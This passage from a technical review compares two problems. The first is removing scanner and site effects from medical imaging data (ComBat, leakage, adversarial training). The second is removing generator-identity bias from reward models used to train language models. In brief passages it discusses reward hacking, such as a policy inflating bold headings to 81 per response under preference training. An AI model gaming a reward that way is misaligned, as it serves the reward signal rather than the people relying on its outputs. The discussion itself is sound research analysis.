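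On competition mathematics, judges trained on answers from older generators were 0.9 to 6.2 points less accurate on answers from newer ones. Part of this drop is probably due to harder test pairs, since the same models without judge training also lost 2.7 to 4.7 points. The effect of retraining is clearer because the judges are compared on the same test. On the newer generators' answers, judges trained on those generators scored 0.3 to 7.6 points higher than judges trained on the older ones, with the largest gain for Ministral 8B. A judge that had also learned the old generators' win rates would have to relearn those too.

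A developer can use the prior without having the reward model learn it, by keeping a separate table of win rates and combining it with a content score, using weights like those in the formula above. The table is easy to update when a new version appears and to leave out when every response comes from one policy. The prior is much harder to separate out once a reward model has absorbed it through style.

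### Where the comparison with hospitals fails

Hospitals and generators can both predict the label because of real differences between sources. Both also leave recognisable traces unrelated to those differences, and a model that relies on these traces can fail when the association between source and label changes.

But a hospital with more pneumonia cases usually has them because sicker people go there, not because it causes the disease. A model could therefore, in principle, detect pneumonia from the lungs without using any trace of the hospital. A generator does cause the quality of its answers. Their accuracy and level of detail are as much traces of the generator as the phrases it often uses, so a method that removes everything the generator influenced would also remove accuracy and detail.

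A hospital's treatment affects intensive-care deaths and hospital infections, which makes them a closer parallel to the quality of a generator's responses. Much of the case for local models is based on outcomes of this kind, so it applies to preference data better than the pneumonia studies do.

Generators also change faster than hospitals do. A hospital can often collect new records under much the same conditions for years, although its data does drift as patients and practices change. *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced* (2023) proposes repeatedly testing deployed models on a hospital's own patients. Developers replace generators within months, so by the time annotators have made enough comparisons to measure a generator's win rate well, a successor may already be out.

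Finally, a policy adapts to whatever its training rewards, whereas a patient's lungs do not adapt to the diagnostic model. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* describes a small experiment that trained Llama 3.2 3B to prefer responses with three bold section headings over responses with two. The model averaged 5.9 headings per response before training and 81.1 afterwards, when it made nearly every word a heading. When both responses in each training pair had three headings, the average barely changed, at 6.1.

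That experiment shows that a policy can move well beyond the examples that people or models preferred. If a strong generator had won its comparisons with three headings per answer, those wins would not be evidence that an answer with 81 headings is good. However, the experiment trained the policy directly on pairs chosen for their headings, so it does not show how far an ordinary reward model would push a policy.

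## The case for removing site differences from medical data

Two scanners can produce different measurements of the same patient. If one makes the outer layer of the brain look 0.2 mm thicker than the other, researchers can subtract the difference without losing information about disease. Harmonization is the attempt to remove such technical differences while keeping the biological ones.

Researchers need harmonization because they combine scans from many hospitals. A single hospital rarely sees enough patients to study a rare disorder or to cover every age. Differences between scanners add noise to the combined data, which can hide real effects. If the hospitals also treat different kinds of patients, scanner differences can be mistaken for differences between the patients.

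A method for removing site differences can succeed in three ways. It can make the site harder to detect, keep a diagnostic model accurate at the hospitals that supplied the training data, or make the model more accurate at a new hospital. The third matters most to a hospital considering a model, but most studies report only the first two.

### How ComBat adjusts a measurement

One of the most widely used methods, ComBat, comes from genetics. Microarrays measure the activity of thousands of genes at once, and laboratories process the samples in batches, with slightly different reagents and equipment each time. Johnson, Rabinovic and Li (2007) designed ComBat to work with small batches. They wrote in *‘Combatting’ Batch Effects When Combining Batches of Gene Expression Microarray Data* that existing corrections needed more than 25 samples per batch, and that most studies had far fewer. *Removing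 Batch Effects in Analysis of Expression Microarray Data* (Chen, Grennan and colleagues, 2011) compared six programs for this task, and ComBat beat the other five by most measures.

Fortin, Parker and colleagues (2017), in *Harmonization of multi-site diffusion tensor imaging data*, adapted the method to brain scans. ComBat treats a measurement as a sum of parts:

$$y_{ijv} = \alpha_v + X_{ij}\beta_v + \gamma_{iv} + \delta_{iv}\,\varepsilon_{ijv}$$

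Here $y_{ijv}$ is the value of feature $v$, such as the thickness of one brain region, for person $j$ at site $i$. The overall mean of the feature is $\alpha_v$. The covariates $X_{ij}$ are known traits of the person, such as age and sex, and $\beta_v$ is the effect of each covariate on the feature. The site adds a constant shift $\gamma_{iv}$ and multiplies the person's own deviation $\varepsilon_{ijv}$ by a scale factor $\delta_{iv}$.

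ComBat estimates all of these, subtracts the parts it can explain, divides the remainder by the site's scale factor, and adds the mean and the covariate effects back:

$$y^{\text{adjusted}}_{ijv} = \frac{y_{ijv} - \hat\alpha_v - X_{ij}\hat\beta_v - \gamma^*_{iv}}{\delta^*_{iv}} + \hat\alpha_v + X_{ij}\hat\beta_v$$

Suppose a brain region averages 2.60 mm thick at age 40 and thins by 0.005 mm a year, so its expected thickness at age 60 is 2.50 mm. Hospital B's scanner adds 0.20 mm and multiplies individual differences from the expected thickness by 1.25. A 60-year-old at hospital B has a measured thickness of 2.80 mm. Subtracting the expected 2.50 and the scanner's 0.20 leaves 0.10, dividing by 1.25 gives 0.08, and adding back 2.50 gives an adjusted thickness of 2.58 mm. After adjustment, the region is 0.08 mm thicker than average for that age, instead of 0.30 mm.

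The stars on $\gamma^*$ and $\delta^*$ mark estimates that ComBat has pooled across features. With only a few scans from a site, an estimate based on one brain region is unreliable. ComBat therefore assumes that a site's shifts in different regions follow a bell curve around the site's average shift, and it makes a similar assumption about the scale factors. It then moves each region's estimate towards the average. For the shift, the calculation is

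$$\gamma^*_{iv} = w\,\hat\gamma_{iv} + (1-w)\,\bar\gamma_i, \qquad w = \frac{\tau_i^2}{\tau_i^2 + s^2/n_i}$$

where $\hat\gamma_{iv}$ is the estimate from one region alone, $\bar\gamma_i$ is the site's average over all regions, $\tau_i^2$ is the variance of the site's shifts between regions, $s^2$ is the variance of the measurements at the site and $n_i$ is the number of people scanned there. The formula for weighing a generator's record against one of its responses has the same form.

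Say that one region suggests a shift of 0.30 mm, the site's average is 0.15 mm, $\tau_i$ is 0.05 mm and $s^2$ is 0.05. With ten people the region's own estimate gets a weight of one third, and the pooled shift is 0.20 mm. With 100 people the weight rises to five sixths and the shift to 0.275 mm. (ComBat actually puts the features on a common scale before it pools them.)

### Evidence from brain scans

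The study that introduced ComBat to brain imaging used diffusion scans, which show how water moves through the brain's white matter. It compared scans of 105 healthy young people from each of two scanners, with the groups matched for age, sex, ethnicity and handedness. A standard measure of the direction of water movement differed significantly between the scanners at 69,475 of 69,693 locations before ComBat was applied and at none afterward. Applying one shift and one scale factor to the whole brain did not work nearly as well, because the differences between scanners were larger in some regions than in others.

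After ComBat, the measure also changed with age at more locations than after any of the other methods, which suggests that ComBat preserved biological variation. But the two groups were matched for age, so ComBat did not have to separate the effect of age from that of the scanner.

A second study, *Harmonization of cortical thickness measurements across scanners and sites* (Fortin, Cullen and colleagues, 2018), measured the thickness of 98 brain regions in 187 people with depression at four US hospitals. It was a harder case because the patients in Texas were older than the rest.

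| Correction | Accuracy at identifying the hospital | Variation in typical thickness explained by age |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.6% | 23% |
| Site effects removed, ignoring age | 40.5% | 26% |
| Site effects removed, allowing for age | 38.7% | 33% |
| ComBat | 36.3% | 33% |

Guessing would give 36.9%, so ComBat hid the hospital from this classifier completely. Hiding the site is not enough, however. The correction in the second row hid the hospital almost as well, but it also removed some of the effect of age, because the older patients were concentrated at one hospital.

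In the same study's second dataset, which came from seven scanners, ComBat reduced a classifier's accuracy at identifying the scanner from 67.7% to 41.0%. Always guessing the most common scanner would be right 33% of the time. The remaining accuracy above 33% may not be a failure of ComBat, because the scanners had examined different mixes of people. A method that preserves the effects of age and sex also preserves any information about the scanner that those effects carry.

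### When site and diagnosis overlap

If hospital A scans only patients and hospital B scans only healthy people, the difference between their averages is the effect of the disease plus the difference between the scanners. ComBat's model fits equally well whether the disease accounts for all of that difference or none of it. More scans of the same kind can't separate the two effects, so other evidence is needed, such as scans of the same people on both machines. In *Impact of Leakage on Data Harmonization in Machine Learning Pipelines*, Nieto, Eickhoff and colleagues (2024) created datasets with a strong overlap between site and diagnosis, but had to leave a few exceptions at each site for the calculation to run.

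When hospital and diagnosis partly overlap, a simple correction can be calculated, but it removes part of the disease's effect from the data. Suppose hospital A has 90 patients and 10 healthy people, hospital B has 10 patients and 90 healthy people, and the scanners are identical. The disease thins a brain region by 0.30 mm. Hospital A's average is then 0.24 mm lower than hospital B's, entirely because it has more patients. If researchers subtract each hospital's average from its scans, the overall difference between patients and healthy people shrinks from 0.30 to 0.11 mm.

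To prevent this, researchers can include the diagnosis as a covariate in ComBat. ComBat then estimates the disease's effect by comparing patients with healthy people within each hospital, and leaves that effect in the adjusted data. In the example, it would recover the 0.30 mm on average.

But this can make researchers far too confident in the results of later analyses, as Nygaard, Rødland and Hovig (2015) showed in *Methods that remove batch effects while retaining group differences*. Each hospital in the example has only ten people in its smaller group, so the comparison inside it is imprecise. The adjusted dataset doesn't show this imprecision, so a researcher who receives it sees 100 patients and 100 healthy people and analyses them as if they had all come from one hospital.

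For two groups, the loss of information has a simple formula. If hospital $i$ has $n_{iA}$ patients and $n_{iB}$ healthy people, the real and apparent amounts of information are

$$\nu = \sum_i \frac{1}{1/n_{iA} + 1/n_{iB}}, \qquad \nu_0 = \frac{1}{1/n_A + 1/n_B}$$

where $n_A$ and $n_B$ are the totals. In the example $\nu$ is 18 and $\nu_0$ is 50. The later analysis will therefore underestimate its standard error by a factor of 1.67, and a test that should raise a false alarm 5% of the time will raise one about 24% of the time. Ten times as many people in the same proportions would not change this, since both quantities would grow tenfold. Nygaard and colleagues found the same thing when they ran ComBat on random numbers. The excess of small p-values persisted as they went from 12 samples to 1,200.

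They also reanalysed a published comparison of a multiple sclerosis drug with its generic version. The laboratory had distributed the two treatments very unevenly over 17 microarray chips. After they adjusted the data with ComBat, set to preserve treatment differences, 2,011 genes appeared to differ between the drugs. When they left the data unadjusted and accounted for the chip in the statistical test, 11 genes did. In a second dataset with a milder imbalance, the gene counts were 1,003 and 377.

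*Overcoming the impacts of two-step batch effect correction* (2021) calls the safer approach a one-step method, because one model handles both the batch and the comparison of interest. This method suits studies that test whether a gene differs between two groups. It is less useful for building a diagnostic model, because a model that receives the hospital as an input can use it as a shortcut to predict the diagnosis, which harmonization was supposed to prevent.

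### Leakage into the test

Developers test a diagnostic model on patients who stand in for future ones, so nothing about those patients should influence the model or its inputs before the test. When something does, the test score is too high. This is called leakage, and harmonization can cause it in two ways.

Many researchers harmonize the whole dataset before splitting it into training and test sets, which leaks information from the test scans into the estimated site effects. According to Nieto and colleagues, the studies that introduced ComBat to brain imaging did this. The other leak occurs when the diagnosis is a covariate. The formula for the adjusted value includes the covariates $X_{ij}$, so researchers need a test patient's diagnosis to harmonize the scan that the model will use to predict that diagnosis.

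For the 60-year-old at hospital B, the adjusted thickness is 2.58 mm, as before, if the label is "healthy". If the label is "patient" and the disease thins the region by 0.30 mm, the expected thickness drops to 2.20 mm and the same scan is adjusted to 2.52 mm. A model trained on hundreds of regions with similar changes could learn to detect the label. The leak depends on the scale factor, because the covariates would cancel out of the formula if $\delta^*$ were 1.

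In *Efficacy of MRI data harmonization in the age of machine learning* (2024), Marzi, Giannelli and colleagues measured the effect of harmonizing scans before splitting them into training and test sets, using scans of 1,740 healthy people from 36 sites. Before harmonization, a classifier identified the site from the thickness of the brain's outer layer with a balanced accuracy of 28%, against about 3% for guessing. Accuracy fell to 6% when they harmonized all the data together and to 7% when they estimated the site effects from the training data alone. Among children from 11 sites, accuracy was 45% before harmonization, 9% when all the data were harmonized together and 13% when the site effects were estimated from the training data alone.

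Eight comparisons of this kind covered two types of measurement in four age groups. Harmonizing all the data together seemed to make the site undetectable in at least four of them. Without this leakage, the site became undetectable in only one, though it was harder to detect in all eight. Leakage can therefore make a harmonization method look better at hiding the site, as well as make a diagnostic model look more accurate.

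In age prediction, harmonizing before the split reduced the typical error by only 0.2 years at most. In simulations with 36 sites, the error looked 0.84 years too small with 25 people per site but only 0.04 years too small with 250, so the problem mainly affects datasets made up of many small sites. These figures probably leave out the leak through labels, because age was one of the covariates and even harmonizing after the split would have needed the test subjects' true ages.

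Nieto and colleagues tested both leaks. They built two versions of each dataset, one in which the site strongly predicted the answer and one in which every site had the same mix of answers. In the first version, the age data had four sites, each with its own age range, and the dementia data had one site with 100 patients and 10 healthy people and another with the reverse. The table shows the results when site and answer overlapped strongly. The age row gives the average error in years, so lower is better, and the other rows are AUCs.

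| Task | No harmonization | ComBat, answer not protected | ComBat using test labels | ComBat on all data before the split | PrettYharmonize |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 6.20 | 15.93 | 4.28 | 3.82 | 4.12 |
| Sex | 0.969 | 0.703 | 0.967 | 0.975 | 0.968 |
| Dementia or mild impairment | 0.813 | 0.638 | 0.838 | 0.839 | 0.843 |
| Survival of sepsis | 0.766 | 0.572 | 0.790 | 0.800 | 0.859 |

When ComBat was not set to preserve the variable being predicted, it removed most of the information the models needed. In the age task, the model predicted the average age for everyone. ComBat seemed to help on most tasks when it did preserve that variable, but a hospital could not reproduce this because it would need to know each patient's diagnosis in advance.

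The gains disappeared when every site had the same mix of people. Age errors ranged from 6.0 to 6.3 years across the five approaches. The AUCs for sex and dementia differed by less than 0.01, and for sepsis the unharmonized data gave the highest score. If scanner noise had limited these models, harmonization should have helped here too. Nieto and colleagues accept that it might help on other data.

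### Harmonizing without the answer

PrettYharmonize, in the last column, is the same group's attempt to avoid the leak. It harmonizes each test case once for every possible answer and makes a prediction from each version. A second model, trained to recognize how these predictions differ when the assumed answer is right, then makes the final prediction. In simulated data that contained only site effects, an ordinary classifier was 75% to 83% accurate, while PrettYharmonize was 52% to 59% accurate, close to the 50% expected by chance.

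On real data, the method's advantage depended on the overlap between hospital and outcome. For sepsis, it scored 0.859 when the hospital predicted survival, compared with 0.766 without harmonization. When the hospital did not predict survival, the method scored 0.710, compared with 0.723 without harmonization. The method is told which hospital each test patient comes from, so some of its gain may come from using the hospital to predict survival. Testing it at hospitals where the association was reversed would settle this.

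Another approach estimates site effects from healthy people only, then removes those effects from everyone's data. *Effect of data harmonization of multicentric dataset in ASD/TD classification* (2023), a study of autism, describes this use of ComBat. Because patients are not used in the estimate, researchers don't need to take steps to protect differences related to diagnosis. But every site must have scanned enough healthy people, and the most confounded datasets don't meet this requirement.

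Practice has improved since the early studies. *Early detection of Alzheimer’s disease via multimodal MRI and machine learning* (2026), for example, describes estimating site effects from training data alone. But in *Imputation-Based Harmonization Mitigates Site Effects Without Data Leakage in Machine Learning Studies* (2026), Hillman, Chen and colleagues find that current pipelines still leak information from the test data, leave some of the site effect in place, or weaken real biological associations. They propose estimating the unknown diagnoses of test patients, and report high accuracy without inflated scores on simulated data and on scans from two studies of ageing.

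ComBat still cannot adjust the first scan from a new hospital, because it has no estimate of that hospital's shift or scale. Staff would first have to collect a set of scans from the hospital. *A generalizable normative deep autoencoder for brain morphological anomaly detection* takes this approach, harmonizing scans from outside sites with the model's training data before using the model on them. If the new hospital's patients differ from the earlier ones in ways the covariates miss, the adjustment will treat those differences as scanner effects.

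### Cropping and cleaning the images

ComBat works on measurements that software has already extracted. A neural network that reads the image itself can pick up markers, borders and positioning, so some researchers try to clean the image first. Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues did this for COVID-19 in *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021). They avoided images copied from journal articles and X-rays of children, which had made earlier datasets too easy. They kept only frontal views, converted every image to one format and cropped it to a box around the lungs, which removed dates, letters and arrows near the edges.

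They then trained a network to distinguish COVID-19 from other kinds of pneumonia, taking each class from a single source.

| Training images | AUC on new images from the same sources | AUC on images from other sources |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 from Germany, pneumonia from the NIH | 1.00 | 0.38 |
| COVID-19 and pneumonia from the Valencia region of Spain | 0.96 | 0.63 |

An AUC of 0.38 is worse than guessing, so what the network had learned about the original sources misled it on the new ones. A perfect score on the familiar sources is also suspicious, because radiologists cannot reliably diagnose COVID-19 from an X-ray alone. Taking both classes from the same regional health system worked better than cropping alone, though the drop in performance was still large.

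The study did not compare cropped images with uncropped ones, so cropping may have helped somewhat. But there was little reason to expect it to be enough. Zech and colleagues had found that the hospital can be identified from most small regions of a chest X-ray, and a box around the lungs contains many of those regions.

Ben Ahmed and colleagues then trained the German–NIH network further on 80 COVID-19 images from Spain and 80 pneumonia images from CheXpert, an American collection. Accuracy on those two sources improved, but each source again supplied only one class, so the network could have improved by learning to recognize the two new sources. The researchers say they have not yet shown that it learned anything medically relevant, and maps of the image areas that influenced it were inconclusive.

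### Training a network to hide the site

Instead of cleaning the images, developers can train the diagnostic network to discard information about the site. In adversarial training, an encoder converts each image into a list of features. One network predicts the diagnosis from those features, and another predicts the site. Training improves the site network's predictions, but it also changes the encoder so that the site network fails while the diagnosis network still succeeds.

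Dinsdale, Jenkinson and Namburete (2021), in *Deep learning-based unlearning of dataset bias for MRI harmonisation and confound removal*, alternate between three steps. They train the encoder and the main prediction network together, then train the site network while the encoder stays fixed, and then change the encoder to reduce a "confusion loss":

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{conf}} = -\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} \log p_s$$

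Here $S$ is the number of sites and $p_s$ is the probability that the site network assigns to site $s$. The loss is lowest when the network assigns every site the same probability. With two sites, it is 0.69 for a 50–50 answer and 2.31 for a 99–1 answer, whichever site is correct. Training the encoder to make the site network wrong would not work as well, because a network that always picks the wrong one of two sites still distinguishes between them.

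In their experiments on predicting age from brain scans, the site became much harder to identify and the predictions stayed about as accurate. ComBat succeeded in the same two ways. But although the site network failed to identify the site during training, a different classifier trained afterwards may still be able to.

The correlation between site and diagnosis also limits adversarial training. Suppose an encoder removed every difference between images from Mount Sinai, where 34.2% of the X-rays showed pneumonia, and the NIH, where 1.2% did. The diagnosis network would then receive the same mix of features from both hospitals, so it would label the same share $p$ of each hospital's images as pneumonia. Its error rate would be at least $|p - 0.342|$ at Mount Sinai and $|p - 0.012|$ at the NIH. The two error rates would add up to at least 33 percentage points, whatever $p$ is and however clearly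 the disease shows in the images.

Developers can avoid this by hiding the site only among comparable people. For instance, they can make the features of pneumonia patients from the two hospitals look alike, and separately do the same for patients without pneumonia. Dinsdale and colleagues similarly applied the site-hiding step only to people in the overlapping age range when their datasets covered different ages. This approach requires the sites to have some comparable people.

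### Accuracy at hospitals outside the training data

Removing the differences between known hospitals does not necessarily help at a new one, whose scanner may differ in other ways. Machine-learning researchers study this problem, called domain generalization, by training a model on several sources and testing it on one left out of training.

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, a test suite of seven image collections in which every method gets the same network and the same amount of tuning. No method, adversarial training included, beat ordinary training by more than one percentage point on average. Much of the progress reported in earlier papers had apparently come from comparing well-tuned new methods with badly tuned old ones.

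The best-known medical test is the Camelyon17 task in *WILDS*, a benchmark by Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2021). A network learns to detect tumours in lymph node tissue from three hospitals and is then tested on tissue from another. Ordinary training gave 93.2% accuracy on new images from the training hospitals and 70.3% at the test hospital. CORAL, which makes the features from different hospitals statistically similar, gave 95.4% and 59.5%. Anyone who had tested only at the training hospitals would have preferred CORAL. Results at the test hospital varied by six to eight points between training runs, so they are stronger evidence that CORAL doesn't help than that it does harm.

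In a 2022 follow-up, the same group also gave the methods unlabelled images. Adversarial training reached 68.4% at the test hospital. Ordinary training with augmentation, which randomly alters the training images, reached 82.0%, and a network first trained on unlabelled tissue images reached 91.4%.

A larger comparison supports the same conclusion. In *Benchmarking Domain Generalization Algorithms in Computational Pathology*, Zamanitajeddin, Jahanifar and colleagues (2024) tested 30 methods on three tasks, with 7,560 training runs in total. Learning from unlabelled images and randomly varying the stain colours consistently did best. Varying the colours removes one kind of source information, because a network cannot rely on a hospital's usual shade of pink if the shade changes each time. This method needs no site labels and does not alter the tissue's structure in the image.

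Pathology foundation models learn from unlabelled images, but their embeddings still reveal the hospital. A model can therefore become more accurate at new hospitals while the site stays easy to detect. CORAL showed the reverse, making hospitals look more alike without improving accuracy at a new one.

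## The case for removing source information from reward models

The main argument for removing source information is that a generator's track record does not help train a policy, but a reward model's bias toward some generator's style can still mislead the training.

Reward models may also exaggerate associations in their data. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, used a language model to write pairs of responses that differed mainly in one feature, such as length, jargon or vagueness. People's choices correlated slightly negatively with these features (−0.12 on average), while a reward model's choices correlated positively (0.36). If reward models treat a generator's style the same way, they will favour it more than the annotators did.

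Removing source information also costs less than collecting new preferences. Developers can do it by changing the training objective, the existing pairs, the model's internal representation or its scores. Most of these methods come from research on length and formatting, and researchers have tested only two of those described here on generator identity.

### A separate head for each shortcut

ODIN, which Lichang Chen and colleagues introduced in 2024, gives a reward model two output layers, or heads, whose scores add up to the reward. *RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) explains that training pushes one head to follow the length of the response and keeps the other independent of it. Developers then discard the length head. Liu and colleagues trained a language model on preferences labelled by the remaining head, and its responses averaged 1,559 characters, compared with 2,416 using labels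 from an ordinary reward model. The original ODIN deals only with length.

In their audit of emotion descriptions, Yang and colleagues added a third head for the generator. The reward for a description is $r = r_C + r_L + r_G$, the sum of a content, a length and a generator score. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(d^+) - r(d^-)\big) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{dec}} + \lambda_o\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{orth}}$$

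$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{dec}} = \big|\operatorname{corr}(r_C,\ell)\big| - \operatorname{corr}(r_L,\ell) + \big|\operatorname{corr}(r_C,\pi)\big| - \operatorname{corr}(r_G,\pi)$$

where $d^+$ and $d^-$ are the chosen and rejected descriptions, $\ell$ is length, $\pi$ is the generator's win rate in the training data and $\operatorname{corr}$ is the correlation within a training batch. The first term is the usual loss. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{dec}}$ penalises the content head for any correlation with length or win rate, and rewards the other two heads for absorbing those correlations. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{orth}}$ penalises overlap between the content head's weights and those of the other heads. Both $\lambda$ and $\lambda_o$ were 1. After training, only the content head scores the descriptions.

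The penalty did what it was designed to do. In the text-only version, the content head's correlations with length and win rate fell below 0.1, and it picked the favourite in 48% of counter-prior pairs, about as often as chance. But it could no longer predict the annotators' choices (scores are weighted F1):

| Reward model | All pairs | Counter-prior pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Text only, without the penalty | 61.3 | 26.6 |
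| Text only, content head | 50.5 | 52.9 |
| Video and sound, without the penalty | 58.2 | 32.7 |
| Video and sound, content head | 46.2 | 58.4 |

There may have been no content signal to find. The text-only model never saw the video, so it could not check descriptions against the footage. The other model could, but it did worse than chance overall. It had also started to lean against the favourites, picking them only 42.4% of the time, so its score of 58.4 on counter-prior pairs is not evidence of good judgement.

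Yang and colleagues acknowledge the other reading, that the penalty removed the content signal. If some generators win because they write better descriptions, then quality is correlated with win rate. Even a perfect judge of quality would then incur the penalty, because the loss does not compare only descriptions of equal quality.

The second reading probably can't explain the whole result. A description's quality is its generator's average plus its own deviation from that average. The penalty targets the average, but the deviations are unrelated to win rate, so a head that measured them well would still have beaten chance. Either the descriptions from each generator varied little in quality, or about 1,300 training pairs with one annotator each were too few to learn from. Same-source pairs would help decide between these, but the dataset has none.

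### Pairs that break the association

RRM, the method that Liu and colleagues propose, changes the data instead. It targets any feature that predicts winning regardless of the prompt, so developers do not have to name the feature in advance. For each prompt, the method borrows responses written for other prompts and labels the new pairs by three rules:

- If both responses were written for this prompt, the original label stays.
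- If only one was, that one wins.
- If neither was, the result is a tie.

Suppose generator A usually beats generator B. A new pair might combine a question about tax, B's losing answer to it, and A's winning answer to a question about gardening. B's answer wins this pair because it is the only one that addresses the question, so a reward model that relies on the source prior gets it wrong. A model that relies on bold type, length or any other habit of A's also gets it wrong.

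Each original pair yields 14 new ones. Liu and colleagues took a random half of the new pairs and kept only those on which an ordinary reward model was clearly wrong. Adding these increased the training set from 700,000 to 2.4 million pairs. Accuracy on RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, rose from 80.6% to 84.2%. Most of the gain came from difficult chat questions (51.5% to 65.6%), while accuracy on reasoning fell from 94.6% to 90.6%.

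"RRM: Robust Reward Model Training Mitigates Reward Hacking" does not test generator identity, but one of its experiments comes close. The experiment added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 10% of the chosen responses in the training data, much as a generator whose responses are often preferred might have a habitual opening. It then added the phrase at random to new responses and had reward models pick the best of 8 or 64. The model trained with RRM picked responses with the phrase less often than the ordinary one did.

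A source shortcut could still survive this training. A reward model could check whether each response fits the prompt and favour A when both do. This rule fits all the new pairs, including the ties, and fits the original pairs as well as the source prior did. Liu and colleagues argue that their data remove the effect of artefacts on the label, but they define an artefact as something that does not depend on the prompt. That definition excludes a preference for A that applies only to relevant responses.

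Bharadwaj and colleagues used a language model to add more of one unwanted feature to a response, then marked the altered version as rejected in a new pair. For their measurements, they also had the model rewrite the altered version to undo the change, so that both responses in a pair carried traces of rewriting. Further training on the new pairs lowered the rate at which reward models disagreed with the human majority from 39.4% to 32.5%, while performance on RewardBench stayed about the same. The features were length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness, and again did not include generator identity.

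### Changing how much each pair counts

A third way to change the data is to weight some pairs more than others. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) calculated weights for 74,508 preference pairs by estimating how each pair affects a reward model's bias towards style.

They measured the bias with RM-Bench, which presents each correct and incorrect answer in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting. The correct answer has the richer style in the Easy part, the incorrect answer has it in the Hard part, and the styles match in the Normal part. A model that relies on style does well on Easy and badly on Hard.

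The effect of a pair on one of these parts is its susceptibility:

$$\chi_j(\phi) = -\operatorname{Cov}\big[\phi,\ \ell_j - L\big]$$

Here $\phi$ is the loss on that part of the test, $\ell_j$ is the loss on training pair $j$, and $L$ is the average training loss. The covariance is taken over many slightly altered copies of the trained model. If the copies that do better on pair $j$ tend to do worse on Hard, giving the pair more weight should raise the loss on Hard.

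The researchers then chose a target $d\mu$, a list of desired changes in the losses, which asked for a higher loss on Easy and a lower one on Hard. The weight of each pair is

$$\rho_j = 1 + \alpha\,(\chi^{\dagger} d\mu)_j$$

where $\chi^{\dagger}$ is the pseudo-inverse of the table of susceptibilities, which gives the smallest reweighting expected to produce the target, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. About 5% of the weights came out negative, and for those pairs the researchers swapped the chosen and rejected responses. Finally, they trained a new reward model on the weighted pairs. A second version set separate targets for each of five subject areas.

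| Training | Easy | Normal | Hard | RM-Bench overall | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 66.9% | 77.4% |
| Reweighted, 3 targets | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% | 66.4% | 76.0% |
| Reweighted, 15 targets | 82.0% | 71.2% | 52.6% | 68.6% | 73.1% |

With three targets, the gain on Hard was about as large as the loss on Easy. Accuracy on Normal, where style does not help, hardly changed, so the model relied less on style without getting better at judging content. These scores may also overstate the method's benefit, because both the targets and the test came from RM-Bench, and the researchers consulted RewardBench 2 when they chose their settings.

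As a side effect, the simpler version lowered Easy accuracy from 96.3% to 52.2% on safe questions that a model should answer. The researchers traced much of this drop to 2,112 training pairs in which a long answer had beaten a short refusal. The method had reduced the weight of these pairs, apparently in part because the longer response won. Resetting those weights to 1 reversed about two thirds of the drop and preserved the gain on Hard.

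Wang and colleagues did not measure sensitivity to generators, but one part of their data resembles Dolci Think DPO. An instruction-tuned model wrote the chosen responses and a base model wrote the rejected ones. The version with 15 targets gave these pairs less weight because they helped more on Easy than on Hard. This fits the idea that pairs labelled by source teach style as well as quality.

The method should work for any bias that a benchmark can measure, so developers could replace Hard with counter-prior pairs and Easy with pairs that the favoured generator won. They would need reliable labels, because counter-prior pairs include cases in which an annotator wrongly rejected the better generator's response, and reducing the loss on those cases would mean learning the annotator's mistakes.

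Calculating the susceptibilities took about 2,000 hours on Nvidia B200 chips. The weights can be reused for other models, though they work less well across model families. Weights calculated for Gemma 2 9B raised Hard accuracy by 13.6 points for Gemma 2 27B but by only 2.8 points for Llama 3.1 8B.

### Removing a direction inside the model

Other methods leave the training alone and alter the finished reward model. Fein and colleagues work with its final hidden state $h$, the list of numbers from which it computes the reward. They average $h$ over examples that have an unwanted feature ($\mu_+$) and over examples that lack it ($\mu_-$). The difference gives a direction $p$, and null-space projection removes whatever part of $h$ lies along it:

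$$p = \frac{\mu_+ - \mu_-}{\lVert \mu_+ - \mu_- \rVert}, \qquad h_{\text{null}} = h - (p^{\top} h)\,p$$

In most reward models, the reward is a weighted sum $w^{\top}h$ of the numbers in $h$. The average rewards of the two groups then differ by $w^{\top}(\mu_+ - \mu_-)$. Projection reduces this difference to exactly zero for the examples used to find $p$, but how well it works on other examples is an open question.

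To test for length bias, the researchers compared long and short correct solutions to the same school mathematics problems. Several recent reward models penalised length. One from the Allen Institute scored the correct solution above an incorrect one 81.2% of the time when the correct solution was short, but only 56.2% when it was long. Projection raised the figure for long solutions to 75.5% and barely changed the figure for short ones.

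Projection also worked for expressions of uncertainty. It almost eliminated the average drop of 22.6 points in the five reward models' accuracy when a correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure". Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3% when the researchers removed the length direction, and was also 69.3% when they removed position and uncertainty as well. They tested only whether the loss was smaller than five points, which is a generous margin when the top five models on the leaderboard are about five points apart.

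Fein and colleagues classify sensitivity to a language model's style as resistant to linear correction, and write that a simple global method such as a linear probe cannot work. They support this mostly by argument. They measured the correlation between style and reward, but report no rewards after removing a style direction. They did try projecting out a direction for another bias they call resistant, agreeing with the user. This could not reduce agreement with users who were wrong without reducing agreement with users who were right, or causing other problems.

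They tested whether a linear classifier could separate styles using the hidden states. Across the five reward models, its AUC was 0.66 to 0.85 before they removed one direction and 0.53 to 0.62 afterward. They take the modest starting values as evidence that no single direction captures style. But the AUC for position bias, which they consider correctable, started at 0.64 to 0.94 and fell to between 0.51 and 0.54, and four of the five style values also ended up in that final range. The results therefore do not clearly distinguish style from the biases that projection can reduce.

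Quality is probably the harder problem. If $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ are the averages for generators A and B, projection will equalise their average rewards even if A's answers are more often correct, because the direction between the two averages includes correctness. Researchers might avoid this by adapting the design of the length test. They could find the direction from A's and B's correct answers to the same problems, then check whether the reward model still prefers correct answers to incorrect ones.

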